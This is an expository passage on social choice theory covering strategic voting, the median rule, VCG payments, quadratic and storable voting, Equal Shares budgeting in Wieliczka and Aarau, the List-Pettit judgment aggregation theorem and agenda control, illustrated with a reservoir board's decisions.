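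A separate second round may not reduce strategic voting as much. *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (2023) compared presidential elections in 20 countries, with 74,063 respondents, and found that voters deserted their preferred candidate at least as much in the first round of a runoff as under plurality. This is also survey evidence, so the same doubts about measurement apply.

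### Can complexity protect a rule?

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule might be safe if finding a successful lie took too much computation. Instant runoff looked promising because finding such a lie is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow without limit, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

That describes the worst case, but *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) found that ordinary cases were easy to solve. With 128 voters and 128 candidates, the worst-case bound for an earlier method is more than 10²⁶ steps. Walsh's improved program took an average of about three minutes on a desktop computer of the time to find a successful false ballot or prove that none existed. Ballots sampled from a real vote by ten teams of scientists on spacecraft trajectories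 were also easy. The search was harder with many voters and many candidates, but a single voter could then hardly ever change the result.

The argument fails for the board because three plans allow only six rankings, and a member who knows the other ballots can try all six.

Not knowing the other ballots is a better protection against strategic voting. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network received its own preferences and partial information about the other voters' preferences, such as which candidate a majority preferred in each pair, and then produced a ballot. The researchers measured its average gain over voting honestly.

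The networks easily learned to exploit the Borda count. They gained much less under instant runoff, although a manipulator who knew every ballot could have gained a good deal. Two Condorcet rules, Minimax and Split Cycle, were the most resistant overall. With three options, both break a majority cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority. This can deter a lie, as in the board's first year. The town wants to stop C and can create a cycle by ranking C last. But the narrowest majority is then B's five to four over A, so A, the town's least favorite option, wins.

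These results concern one manipulator among honest voters. The board's farmers could coordinate four ballots, which gives them many more opportunities to manipulate the vote. NP-hardness was again a poor guide to how well a rule resists manipulation in practice. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes options with below-average Borda scores, is also NP-hard to manipulate, but the networks learned to exploit it.

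Even when complexity prevents strategic voting, it may not produce honest ballots. In a laboratory experiment on instant runoff, Dellis and Kröger (2024) found that complexity made strategic voting harder, but people tended to use a rule of thumb instead of reporting their true rankings.

Complicated schemes may also be unnecessary. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) examined 110 ranked-choice elections in New York, Alaska and Portland and calculated the fewest extra ballots that would make a losing candidate win. For candidates within reach of victory, the best plan was always to add ballots supporting the candidate directly rather than a weak rival. Because the study added new ballots rather than falsifying existing ones, its results can help a campaign decide where to look for votes, but they don't show that voters have no reason to lie.

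### The median rule

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may have any ranking at all. If their preferences are single-peaked along one line, a strategyproof rule exists.

Suppose the board has to decide how many of 12 units of water the farms should get. The four farmers want 10, the trust's two members want 6, and the town's three members want 3. If the board takes the average, the farms get about 6.8 units. The farmers can raise this to 7.7 by claiming to want all 12, and the town's members can lower it by claiming that the farms should get none. If the board takes the median, the farms get 6 units, and neither exaggeration changes the result. A farmer who names any number above 6 leaves the median where it is, and naming a lower number can only move the result further from the 10 he wants.

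The rule also withstands collusion. To move the result towards the farms, someone who wanted 6 units or fewer would have to name a higher number, and that person would be worse off. The same holds in the other direction, so no group can misreport in a way that benefits every member who lies.

This argument works for any fixed position in the order, not only the middle. If the board always adopted the second-highest number, members would still have no reason to lie, and the farms would get 10 units. The case for the median therefore depends on majority rule as well as honesty.

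The median doesn't reflect how strongly members care, and it requires options that can be arranged along a single line. Suppose the board also sets water bills. It can take a separate median for each question if members' preferences on one don't depend on the other. But if a farmer would accept higher bills only in return for more water, he may gain by misreporting his preferences. Kim Border and James Jordan proved that when members can have linked preferences like these, any strategyproof rule that always chooses a unanimous favourite must be a dictatorship.

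### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship, the earlier lottery that adopts the favourite on one randomly drawn ballot, is strategyproof whatever the rankings. A ballot matters only if the board draws it, and then the option it names is adopted, so each voter does best by naming her real favourite. In the first year, A has a 4/9 chance of being adopted, B has 3/9 and C has 2/9.

The method is fair in the sense that every seat has the same chance to decide, but it takes no account of compromises. Suppose the farmers and the town both score their favourite at 10, C at 9 and their last choice at 0. The lottery is then worth about 6.4 to the farmers and 5.3 to the town, while C for certain would be worth 9 to each. The trust would also prefer C for certain. If the trust had no seats, C would have no chance.

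Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule involving chance has to be a mixture of rules under which a single voter's ballot decides and rules that allow only two outcomes. The board could use the second kind by drawing two plans at random and holding a majority vote between them. C would win two times in three and B one time in three. Members still have no reason to lie, and the compromise does far better. But the draw might leave out the best plan. If the list included both the leaky version of C and the improved one that everyone prefers, the leaky one could win whenever it was drawn against A. To be sure of avoiding such outcomes without giving anyone a reason to lie, the board has to go back to random dictatorship.

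### Paying for changing the decision

A mechanism can also use payments to encourage honesty, because everyone prefers to pay less. The pivotal mechanism belongs to a family named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each stakeholder reports what a project is worth to them in money, with losses as negative numbers. The project goes ahead if the total is positive. A stakeholder whose report changes the decision pays the net loss that the change causes the others.

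Suppose a new canal is worth $50,000 to the farmers, −$30,000 to the town and −$10,000 to the river trust. The total is $10,000, so the board builds it.

| | Own value | Sum of the others' values | Decision without this group | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | +50 | −40 | Don't build | 40 |
| Town | −30 | +40 | Build | 0 |
| River trust | −10 | +20 | Build | 0 |

The farmers pay 40 and keep a net gain of 10. They can't lower the price by reporting a smaller value, because the price depends only on what the others report. Any report above 40 gets them the canal for 40, and any report below 40 loses it. If the canal were worth only 35 to them, they could still get it by claiming 50, but they would lose 5.

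The town can't gain by exaggerating on its own either. If it reports −50, the total becomes −10 and the board drops the canal. But the town's report changed the decision, so it pays 40, the canal's net value to the other two groups, to avoid a loss of 30.

If the farmers' payment of 40 goes to someone outside the three groups, together they end up 30 worse off than if they had never considered the canal, since the project creates only 10. Using the payment to compensate the town and the trust for the losses they report would reward exaggeration. The town could report a loss of 39 instead of 30. The canal would still go ahead, the farmers would pay 49, and the town would make a profit of 9. To keep everyone honest, a refund must not depend on the recipient's own report, and in general no scheme of such refunds returns exactly what the mechanism collects. The mediator in the earlier water sale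 used a mechanism of the same family but had too little money rather than too much.

The mechanism also measures value by what people would pay, so a wealthy grower may report 50 for a convenience while a poor household reports 5 for something it badly needs. It has the common unit for comparing people's gains that Harsanyi's planner lacked, but only because it counts a dollar as worth the same to everybody. Honesty can also stop being the best strategy for stakeholders who cannot afford the payment. Farmers with only 20 in the bank, for example, have to avoid winning at a price of 40.

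Collusion is a more serious weakness. Suppose the town and the trust each report −100. The total is −150, so the board drops the canal. Removing either report alone would still leave a total of −50, so neither group has changed the decision by itself and neither pays anything, even though together they have blocked a project with a positive total value. The agreement is also easy to keep, because neither can gain by breaking it while the other keeps it. If the town returned to its honest −30, the canal would still fail, but the trust would have to pay 20.

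The farmers could overturn the decision only by reporting more than 200, but they would then have to pay 200 for a canal worth 50. A stakeholder who could register under two names could manipulate the decision without a partner, so the board has to know exactly who is reporting before it can trust the reports.

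## Giving weight to strong preferences and to minorities

If the same majority wins every vote, the minority gets nothing, however honestly everyone votes. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, give an example with 100 citizens, in which 55 always want the opposite of what the other 45 want. Three decisions come up, and each is worth a different amount to the side that wins it:

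| Decision | Worth to each of the 55 | Worth to each of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

Under majority rule, the 55 people in the majority win all three decisions and get 6 points each, and the 45 in the minority get none. If points are comparable between people, the total is also lower than it could be. The third decision is worth 55 points in total to the majority and 135 to the minority, so letting the minority win it would raise the total from 330 to 410. The minority can't win it by trading votes, because the majority already wins every decision and doesn't need the minority's votes.

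*Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) argues that majority rule gives everyone an equal chance to influence the outcome but gives no extra weight to people with more at stake. It also argues that older remedies, including supermajority rules and rights that judges protect, cause problems such as gridlock. Newer proposals either let voters show how much each decision matters to them or guarantee each sizeable group a share of the winning places.

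### Quadratic voting

Suppose the reservoir board votes on a water treatment plant for the town. Each of the town's three members would gain 3 and each of the other six members would lose 1. Majority rule rejects the plant six to three, although the plant would create a net gain of 3.

Quadratic voting lets members buy v votes on a proposal for v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each extra vote costs more than the one before. A member keeps buying until another vote isn't worth its price. If winning is worth u credits to her and an extra vote has a chance p of changing the result, that vote is worth pu credits. When she already has v votes, the next one costs about 2v credits, so she stops at about v = pu/2. If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care.

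Each of the town's members therefore buys three times as many votes as each opponent. If the six opponents buy one vote each, the plant wins by nine votes to six.

Only a squared price has this effect. At a flat price, the tenth vote costs the same as the first, so the people who care most could keep buying until they controlled the result. If v votes cost v³, the number of votes a person bought would rise only with the square root of u. Each of the town's members would then buy about 1.7 votes for every one an opponent bought, and the plant would lose by 5.2 votes to 6.

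Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, studied whether p is the same for everyone. In their model, voters pay with money, and each voter's value is private and independent of the others'. They proved that p differs between voters, but that in a large group it is nearly equal for almost all of them. The exceptions are people with extreme views on the side that expects to lose. When one side is clearly ahead, most people buy very few votes, so the winning margin can be small enough for one such person to overturn it alone. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the group contains such a person falls roughly in inverse proportion, and the expected loss of value approaches zero. Because these results depend on the group being large, they are reassuring for a city but not for a board of nine.

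Paying with money would also let a wealthy grower outbid a poor household, as under the pivotal mechanism. Practical schemes usually give everyone the same number of credits, which have no other use. So if there is only one decision, everyone spends all their credits, and the result is an ordinary majority vote. Credits can show strength of preference only when people have to divide them between several decisions.

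Suppose the board also votes on a new road to the farms and the river. The road is worth 3 to each of the six members who oppose the plant, and would leave each of the town's members worse off by 1. Everyone has 100 credits. The best split for each of the six is 10 credits against the plant and 90 for the road, which gives about 3.2 and 9.5 votes. The town's members put 90 credits for the plant and 10 against the road. The plant passes by about 28 votes to 19, and the road by about 57 to 9.

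Equal budgets measure only how much a person cares about one decision compared with the others. Like relative utilitarianism, they therefore give no extra weight to someone who has more at stake overall.

Quadratic voting also depends on knowing who is voting. Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019) describes a system in which a voter with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on one bill or 5 votes on each of four bills. Someone who splits those credits between four false names can cast 20 votes on a single bill instead of 10, because each name spends 25 credits on 5 votes. With 100 names, the same credits would buy 100 votes. If every name came with its own 100 credits, four names could cast 40 votes. Ordinary voting is also vulnerable to false names, but if every vote took the same number of credits, nobody would gain by splitting a fixed sum between them. Real voters can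 get a similar advantage by spending credits on each other's favourite bills.

### Storable votes

Storable votes are simpler. Each voter gets a stock of votes to spread over a series of yes-or-no decisions, and every vote counts in full, however many the voter puts on one decision. Suppose each of the 100 citizens in the example has three votes. If the 45 put all of theirs on the third decision and the 55 cast one on each decision, the minority wins the third by 135 votes to 55, and the majority still wins the first two.

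The majority can still stop this if it cares enough. It has 165 votes, so it could put 136 on the third decision and win the other two unopposed with the remaining 29. But its members would have to guess the minority's plan and coordinate their votes, and if they guessed wrong, they could lose the decisions that matter most to them. The minority therefore does best when its choice is hard to predict.

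A related method, cumulative voting, lets voters give several votes to one candidate when an election fills several seats. Illinois used it for its lower house until 1980, and American courts have recommended it where minorities lacked fair representation. *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) reports both effects in a laboratory experiment.

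Deciding how many votes to save is hard because the best choice depends on what everyone else will do later. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2003) tested whether people could manage it. In the experiment, 182 students voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three proposals in a row. A computer drew each student's value for each proposal at random, and students earned money when the vote went their way. Very few calculated the best strategy, but nearly all cast more votes when they had more at stake. This was enough to bring total earnings very close to the theoretical prediction.

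Those earnings were higher than under ordinary voting in every session with groups of two or six, but in only one of the four sessions with groups of three. In a small group with an odd number of members, a simple majority already achieves about 97 per cent of the possible value. Storable votes can reduce that value, because a member with votes left at the end can override two others on a matter she barely cares about. For a group of seven with two proposals, the predicted value is 96.9 per cent with storable votes and 97.2 per cent with ordinary voting. Members' values in this experiment were independent, so no minority lost all the time. A nine-member board therefore has much more reason to adopt storable votes if the same members keep losing.

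Casella, Palfrey and Riezman ran experiments with a permanent minority. The minority won about as often as their theory predicted, and total earnings also matched the prediction. Mistakes hurt the minority more than the majority, whose members were likely to win anyway. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used survey responses to simulate elections in which each voter had one extra vote to add to any contest. When the minority felt especially strongly, it had a 15 to 30 per cent chance of winning at least one contest. When it did win, total welfare rose in 85 to 95 per cent of cases.

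### Trials in California and Colorado

Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, compared bonus votes and quadratic voting with majority rule. They recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four proposals for the state's 2016 ballot, which concerned bilingual teaching, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Each person divided 100 points among the proposals to show how much each mattered to them. Half then got a single bonus vote. The other half used a simplified quadratic system, in which they could cast one vote on each of the four proposals, 1.2 votes on each of three, 1.5 on each of two, or 2 on one. These weights are close to the exact quadratic values of 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2.

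Neither system changed any of the four results. The immigration proposal came closest, failing by 124.6 votes to 124.4 under quadratic voting. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each half of their data. On average, the minority won at least one proposal in 35 per cent of the samples with the bonus vote and in 30 per cent with quadratic voting.

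They scored each system on a scale where 0 is the expected result of tossing coins and 100 means that every decision goes to the side with more points. The bonus vote scored 85, against 71 for majority rule in the same samples. Quadratic voting scored 98, against 94 for majority rule. The two groups of respondents differed by chance, so there was less room to improve on majority rule in the second group. The differences in average score were not statistically significant.

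When Casella and Sanchez used the votes people had actually cast, total welfare fell in 28 per cent of the samples with a minority win under the bonus vote, and in 36 per cent under quadratic voting. One reason is that people concentrated their votes too much. Under quadratic voting, 40 per cent chose the single strongest vote, although it was the best choice for only 24 per cent of them.

Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting for a real decision in 2019. According to The Colorado Sun (2019), legislators had about $40 million to spend on bills that would have cost more than $120 million. The year before, each House Democrat had cast 15 votes for 15 bills, which left many bills with nearly equal support. Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that in the 2019 vote, 41 legislators each had 100 tokens to distribute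 among 107 bills. Nobody put all their tokens on one bill, and a bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin.

Chris Hansen, the legislator who organized the vote, said that it gave a clearer signal than before, but that many of the bills would have got money under any procedure. Party leaders still had a large say in the final choices and funded some bills that had ranked low. Some important bills got few votes, which Hansen put down to colleagues not wanting to waste votes on bills that were sure to pass. Saving votes this way makes sense for each legislator, but it means that a bill with a low total may be either unpopular or sure to pass. It also violates quadratic voting's assumption that an extra vote has the same chance of mattering on every bill. Democrats in the state Senate ranked their favourite bills instead. Rachel Zenzinger, who led the process there, thought that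 ranking had achieved a similar result more simply.

The practice spread anyway. *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, by RadicalxChange, the non-profit that promotes the method and supplied the software, reports that Democrats in both chambers used it in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and that Senate Republicans joined in 2022. KUNC's *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system* (2024) reports that a Denver judge ruled in January 2024 that the anonymous votes broke the state's open meetings law. Roberts reports in *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law* that the judge called quadratic voting a useful tool and objected only to the secrecy. But Hansen had valued the secrecy because it let colleagues vote without political pressure. Elected representatives who use the method may have to choose between protecting honest votes and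 letting the public see them.

### The Method of Equal Shares

When a group chooses several things at once, it can give each part of the group a share of the choices. Suppose the board will fund three small repairs and each member may approve any number of proposals. Three members are a third of the board, so if they all approve the same repair, they have a reasonable claim to have it funded as one of the three.

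Justified representation makes this precise. If n voters fill k places, then in any group of at least n/k voters who all approve some option in common, at least one member must approve at least one winner. The condition comes from a 2017 paper by Haris Aziz and colleagues, which *Streamlining Equal Shares* (Kraiczy, Robinson and Elkind, 2025) cites. On the board, such a group needs at least 9/3 = 3 voters, so the town's three seats are enough, but the river trust's two would need another voter to join them.

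Simple vote counting can violate this condition badly. Suppose ten voters have a budget of 10, and every project costs 1. Six voters approve the same ten projects, and the other four approve ten different ones. If the projects with the most votes win, the whole budget goes to the six voters' projects, which have six votes each.

Justified representation would rule that out, but it is a weak condition. It would still hold if the six voters got nine projects and the four got one, because every voter would approve at least one winner. A stronger version, extended justified representation, also takes into account how many places a group deserves. If a group is large enough for four places and agrees on four projects, at least one of its members must approve four or more winners.

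The Method of Equal Shares meets the stronger condition when all projects cost the same. It works as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters, on paper.
2. Find the projects whose supporters still have enough money between them to pay the cost.
3. Fund the one with the most supporters and split its cost equally among them. A supporter who can't afford a full share pays whatever she has left, and counts as only a fraction of a supporter.
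4. Repeat until no remaining project has supporters who can pay for it.

In the example, each voter starts with 1. The first project has six supporters, who pay 1/6 each. After six such projects, they have spent all their money. The other four voters still have 1 each, so they can fund four of their own projects by each paying 1/4 per project. The six voters therefore get six of the ten places, and the other four get four.

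### Equal shares in city budgets

Many cities now let residents vote on how to spend part of the budget, a practice called participatory budgeting. The usual rule funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. In April 2023, the Polish town of Wieliczka became the first place to use the Method of Equal Shares instead. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023) gives the results of the vote, in which 6,586 people chose among 64 environmental projects with a budget of 1 million złoty.

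An equal division gave each voter about 151 złoty, but this would have left part of the budget unspent. About half the voters chose only one project, and if it lost, their shares went unused. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes how the town repeated the calculation, adding 1 złoty to every voter's share each time. It stopped when no other project would fit in the budget, or when another increase would have made the winners exceed it. The final share was about 313 złoty, so a project that cost 100,000 złoty needed at least 320 votes.

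The method funded 30 projects for 995,079 złoty. The team that calculated the results also applied the usual rule to the same ballots:

| | Equal Shares | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voters with none of their projects funded | 18% | 28% |
| Average number of a voter's projects funded | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Farthest any resident lives from a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

The usual rule would have funded four projects that lost under Equal Shares and left the southern part of the municipality with nothing. Equal Shares used the money saved on those four projects to fund eleven others.

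One losing project, a nature trail, cost 100,000 złoty, but its supporters had only 93,900 left after helping to pay for more popular projects. Another, for outdoor lessons, cost 50,000 złoty and failed because its supporters had 49,998. The trail's supporters might have done better to leave the most popular project off their ballots, so that others paid for it and they kept their money for the trail. Equal Shares isn't strategyproof, and this kind of free riding is the most obvious way to exploit it. It is risky, though, because a popular project can lose if too many of its supporters do the same.

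Two months later, the Swiss city of Aarau used the method to choose among 33 projects with a budget of 50,000 francs. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* explains that residents could divide 10 points among at least three projects. About 1,800 of the city's roughly 22,000 residents voted, according to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023). Equal Shares funded 17 projects, while the usual rule would have funded 7, which were more expensive. Every district got some of the money, whereas the usual rule would have given it all to the central district and to citywide projects.

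Both comparisons assume that people would have voted the same way under the old rule, which is uncertain because each city had told voters about the new method. Studies of larger collections of ballots reached similar conclusions. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, in *Participatory Budgeting*, recalculated real city votes and found that Equal Shares would have been considerably fairer. Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, found the same for 35 budgets on every measure of fairness he tried, though voters' total satisfaction was slightly lower.

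Wieliczka's figures show a rise in satisfaction, but they measure it by counting projects, so a flower bed counts as much as a park. The method tends to replace a few large projects with many small ones. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) found that it often drops one or more of the four most popular projects. A city that badly needs one expensive project, such as a bridge, may do better to decide on it separately.

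The Polish town of Świecie used Equal Shares in September 2023 for a budget of 1.07 million złoty, according to *Election Results*. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland have used it too.

### When only one option can win

Proportional methods need an outcome that can be divided among groups. If the board must choose one plan for the dry year, k is 1 and n/k is 9, so justified representation applies only when all nine members approve the same plan. Even then, it requires only that at least one member approve the winner. If everyone approves their first and second choices from the first year, all nine approve C, but the condition would also allow A, which the four farmers approve, or B, which the other five approve.

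Equal Shares doesn't help either. Suppose each plan would use up the whole budget and each member approves only a favourite. No group can pay for its plan from equal shares, so the board has to raise everyone's share until one can. The farmers can pay first because they have the most seats, so A wins, as it would under plurality. If members also approve their second choices, C wins because all nine can help to pay for it, but the method is then just approval voting.

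The board could share out decisions over time. Over nine dry years, for example, the farmers could choose the plan in four, the town in three and the trust in two. But water in a later year won't revive a dead orchard, and the groups may not trust one another to keep the bargain. Storable votes and equal budgets of credits also need more than one decision to work. When a single choice could ruin a minority, its members have to rely on a compromise such as C, on compensation, or on a right to block the decision.

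## Voting on questions that depend on each other

A board often has to answer several questions at once, and the answers to some can settle others. Suppose three board members inspect the dam. They vote on two premises, that the dam leaks and that a repair is affordable, and on whether to repair it. All three agree that the dam should be repaired if and only if both premises hold.

| | The dam leaks | A repair is affordable | Repair it |
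|---|---|---|---|
| Town's member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farmers' member | Yes | No | No |
| Trust's member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict each other. Two of the three members think the dam leaks and two think a repair is affordable, but only the town's member believes both.

In 1986 the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same pattern in a court. A majority of the judges may find that there was a valid contract, another majority that the defendant broke it, and a third majority that he isn't liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that the problem can arise in any group that reasons about connected questions, and called it the discursive dilemma.

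### The List-Pettit theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, asked whether some rule other than majority voting could avoid the problem. They set four requirements:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational in the sense of the last requirement.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments.
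- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
- Collective rationality: the group takes a position on every question, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from its other judgments.

They proved that no rule meets all four when two or more people judge whether each of two independent propositions is true and whether both are true.

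The votes on the dam show why. Two members accept that the dam leaks, two accept that a repair is affordable, and two accept that the board should not repair it. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's decision on each statement depends only on how many members accept it, and the same rule applies to every statement, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is rejecting all three, because the group would then hold that the dam doesn't leak, that a repair is unaffordable and that the board should repair it.

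The argument extends to any larger odd group, because adding members in pairs, one who answers yes throughout and one who answers no throughout, keeps the three numbers equal. In an even group, members can split equally on the repair, and the rule then has to accept both sides or neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later showed that the impossibility remains even if anonymity is weakened to a ban on dictators.

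Majority cycles are a case of the same problem if each comparison, such as "A is better than B", counts as a judgment. The three majority judgments in a cycle can't all be true. Two majorities can't contradict each other directly, because they share at least one member, who would have to contradict herself, but three majorities can form a cycle because they may have no member in common. Arrow's theorem, at least for voters who are never indifferent, follows from a more general version of the List-Pettit result.

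### Premises, conclusions and revisions

Systematicity is the easiest requirement to give up, since a board may have good reasons to treat "the dam leaks" differently from "repair it". The board could vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion from them. It would then repair the dam and could explain why, but it would overrule the two members who oppose the repair.

Voting on each premise separately can even produce a decision that every voter opposes. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that this is right only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise still passes by two votes to one, so the procedure approves the sacrifice.

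Voting on premises also rewards some false votes. The farmers' member thinks the dam leaks but doesn't want the repair. If he votes that it doesn't leak, that premise fails by two to one and the board doesn't repair the dam. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List show that the procedure is strategyproof only for "reason-oriented" members, who care about the group's view of the premises. If members care only about the decision, voting on premises leads in equilibrium to the same judgments as voting on the conclusion.

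A direct vote on the conclusion is strategyproof because it is an ordinary majority vote between two options, but it leaves the board without a position on the premises. If the board must later decide whether to warn the villages downstream, it will have no position on whether the dam leaks.

The two procedures also tend to lead to different mistakes. Suppose each of the three members is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. When the dam leaks and a repair is affordable, the board orders the repair about 61 per cent of the time if it votes on the premises and about 49 per cent if it votes on the conclusion. When the dam leaks but the repair is too expensive, the board orders it anyway about 17 per cent of the time with a vote on the premises and 11 per cent with a vote on the conclusion. A board that fears a burst dam more than a wasted repair therefore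 has a reason to vote on the premises.

The board could instead vote on the questions one at a time and let earlier answers bind later ones. If it accepts that the dam leaks and then votes down the repair, it has to conclude that a repair is unaffordable, although most members disagree. If it first accepts that a repair is affordable and then votes down the repair, it has to conclude that the dam doesn't leak. The answer to the last question always goes against the majority view on that question. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the outcome even if every member votes honestly. Grossi and Pigozzi, in *Judgment Aggregation*, distinguish this agenda manipulation from the manipulation of votes.

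A group can also revise an earlier answer. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it considers cutting other spending, and must either accept the cuts its earlier votes imply or change one of those votes. Revision avoids giving the first vote automatic priority, but other people may already have relied on that vote, and the party needs a way to decide which vote to change.

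One method gives each consistent position a point every time it differs from a member's answer, then chooses the position with the fewest points. For the three members at the dam, the result is a three-way tie, because each member's own position scores four points. The method gives a clear answer if all nine board members vote and each group answers as its member did. Seven then think the dam leaks, five think a repair is affordable and six oppose it. The method overrides the narrowest majority, so the board concludes that it can't afford the repair. Its answer on affordability therefore depends on votes about other questions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rules of this kind generally lose their protection against strategic voting.

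The board can also leave some questions open by accepting only statements that more than two-thirds of its members support, which means at least seven votes out of nine. Any three groups of seven have a member in common, so the board can't accept three statements that contradict each other. In this case it would accept that the dam leaks but decide nothing about the cost or the repair, which is a problem if the leak is getting worse.

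### The last plan wins

The order of votes is just as important when the board compares plans two at a time. In the second year's majority cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If two plans compete first and the winner then faces the third, the plan that enters last always wins. If A and B go first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C go first, B wins and then loses to A. If C and A go first, C wins and then loses to B.

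The agenda setter, who decides which options come to a vote and in what order, can therefore get any of the three plans adopted by saving it until last. In the first year, this power would not have changed the result, because a Condorcet winner such as C wins in any order.

Members who look ahead can upset the agenda setter's scheme. If the first vote is between A and B, members know that A would lose to C in the second vote, while B would beat C. The first vote is therefore a choice between C and B, and B wins by seven to two, with the farmers voting against their own favourite. An agenda setter who expects this can still get A by putting C against A first and saving B for last. Members foresee that C would lose to B and that A would beat B, so they choose A by six to three.

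### From almost anywhere to almost anywhere

The agenda setter has much more influence over the outcome when policies vary along several dimensions, such as water, bills and the level of the river. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that a series of majority votes can then generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. Everybody may like the final policy less than the one they started with.

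A division of water illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the three groups vote as blocs, each cares only about its own share of 12 units, and proposals may leave some water unused:

| | Farmers | Town | River trust | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| First vote | 5 | 5 | 0 | Farmers and town |
| Second vote | 0 | 6 | 1 | Town and trust |
| Third vote | 1 | 0 | 2 | Farmers and trust |

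Each proposal wins the votes of two groups, but after three votes all three have less water than they started with.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain the geometry for policies on a plane, where each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to her favourite point. A median line has no more than half of the favourite points on either side. With an odd number of voters, a policy is unbeatable only if every median line passes through it, which is very unlikely. Otherwise, any current policy is on the same side of some median line as the centre of the voters' favourites. Most favourites are on that line or on its far side, so a majority prefers a proposal just short of the policy's mirror image across the line. That proposal can be further from the centre than the current policy, and the agenda setter can repeat the step to move the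 group further out.

### Why legislatures look stable

Real legislatures don't wander like this. LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* (2011) quotes the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that legislatures pass acts "with reasonable dispatch" and then leave them alone for very long periods. In the most influential explanation, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that institutions produce this stability. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), he considered votes on one dimension at a time. If the board has to settle water and bills separately, nobody can win over a new majority with a package that changes both.

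The status quo's place in the voting order also matters. Feld and colleagues point out that Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts it last, so a new policy has to beat it directly. Under that rule, the board could never move from 4 units each to 1, 0 and 2. McKelvey's agenda setter also has to know everyone's preferences, and members have to vote honestly for any proposal they prefer, however slightly. Even then, if the median lines nearly meet at a point, moving far from the centre takes an impractical number of proposals or wild swings from one side to the other, although moving towards the centre is much easier.

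Riker objected that members who disagree about policies will also disagree about the rules that produce them, so the instability should reappear when they choose the rules. But changing the rules often takes more than a simple majority, and members who try and fail may face retaliation from those in charge.

An agenda setter can still be powerful when outcomes are stable. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) studied a setter who can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. They proved that, given enough rounds, she gets her favourite policy even if voters foresee everything, as long as every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. The board's majority cycle meets this condition if the chair prefers A to B and B to C.

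Suppose C is the default and there are two rounds of voting. The chair first proposes B. If B passes, she will propose A in the second round, and A will beat B. If B fails, she will propose it again, and it will beat C. Members are therefore choosing between A and B in the first round. Six of the nine prefer A, so they vote for B, knowing that it leads to A.

This power depends on a single proposer and a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite other models in which open-ended negotiations severely limit the agenda setter. They also cite evidence that chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. A legislature may therefore be stable partly because it has already adopted what its leaders want.

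### The group as an agent

List and Pettit argue that a group with a purpose needs consistent judgments, even if the outcome depends so much on procedure that it may seem wrong to speak of what the group thinks or wants. A promotions committee or a public body has to justify its decisions to its members and to outsiders, and its earlier judgments are on record. To stay consistent, it must sometimes depart from the majority's view on a particular question. It may then hold a view that no member shares, as when the employees' votes on the premises commit them to a sacrifice they all oppose.

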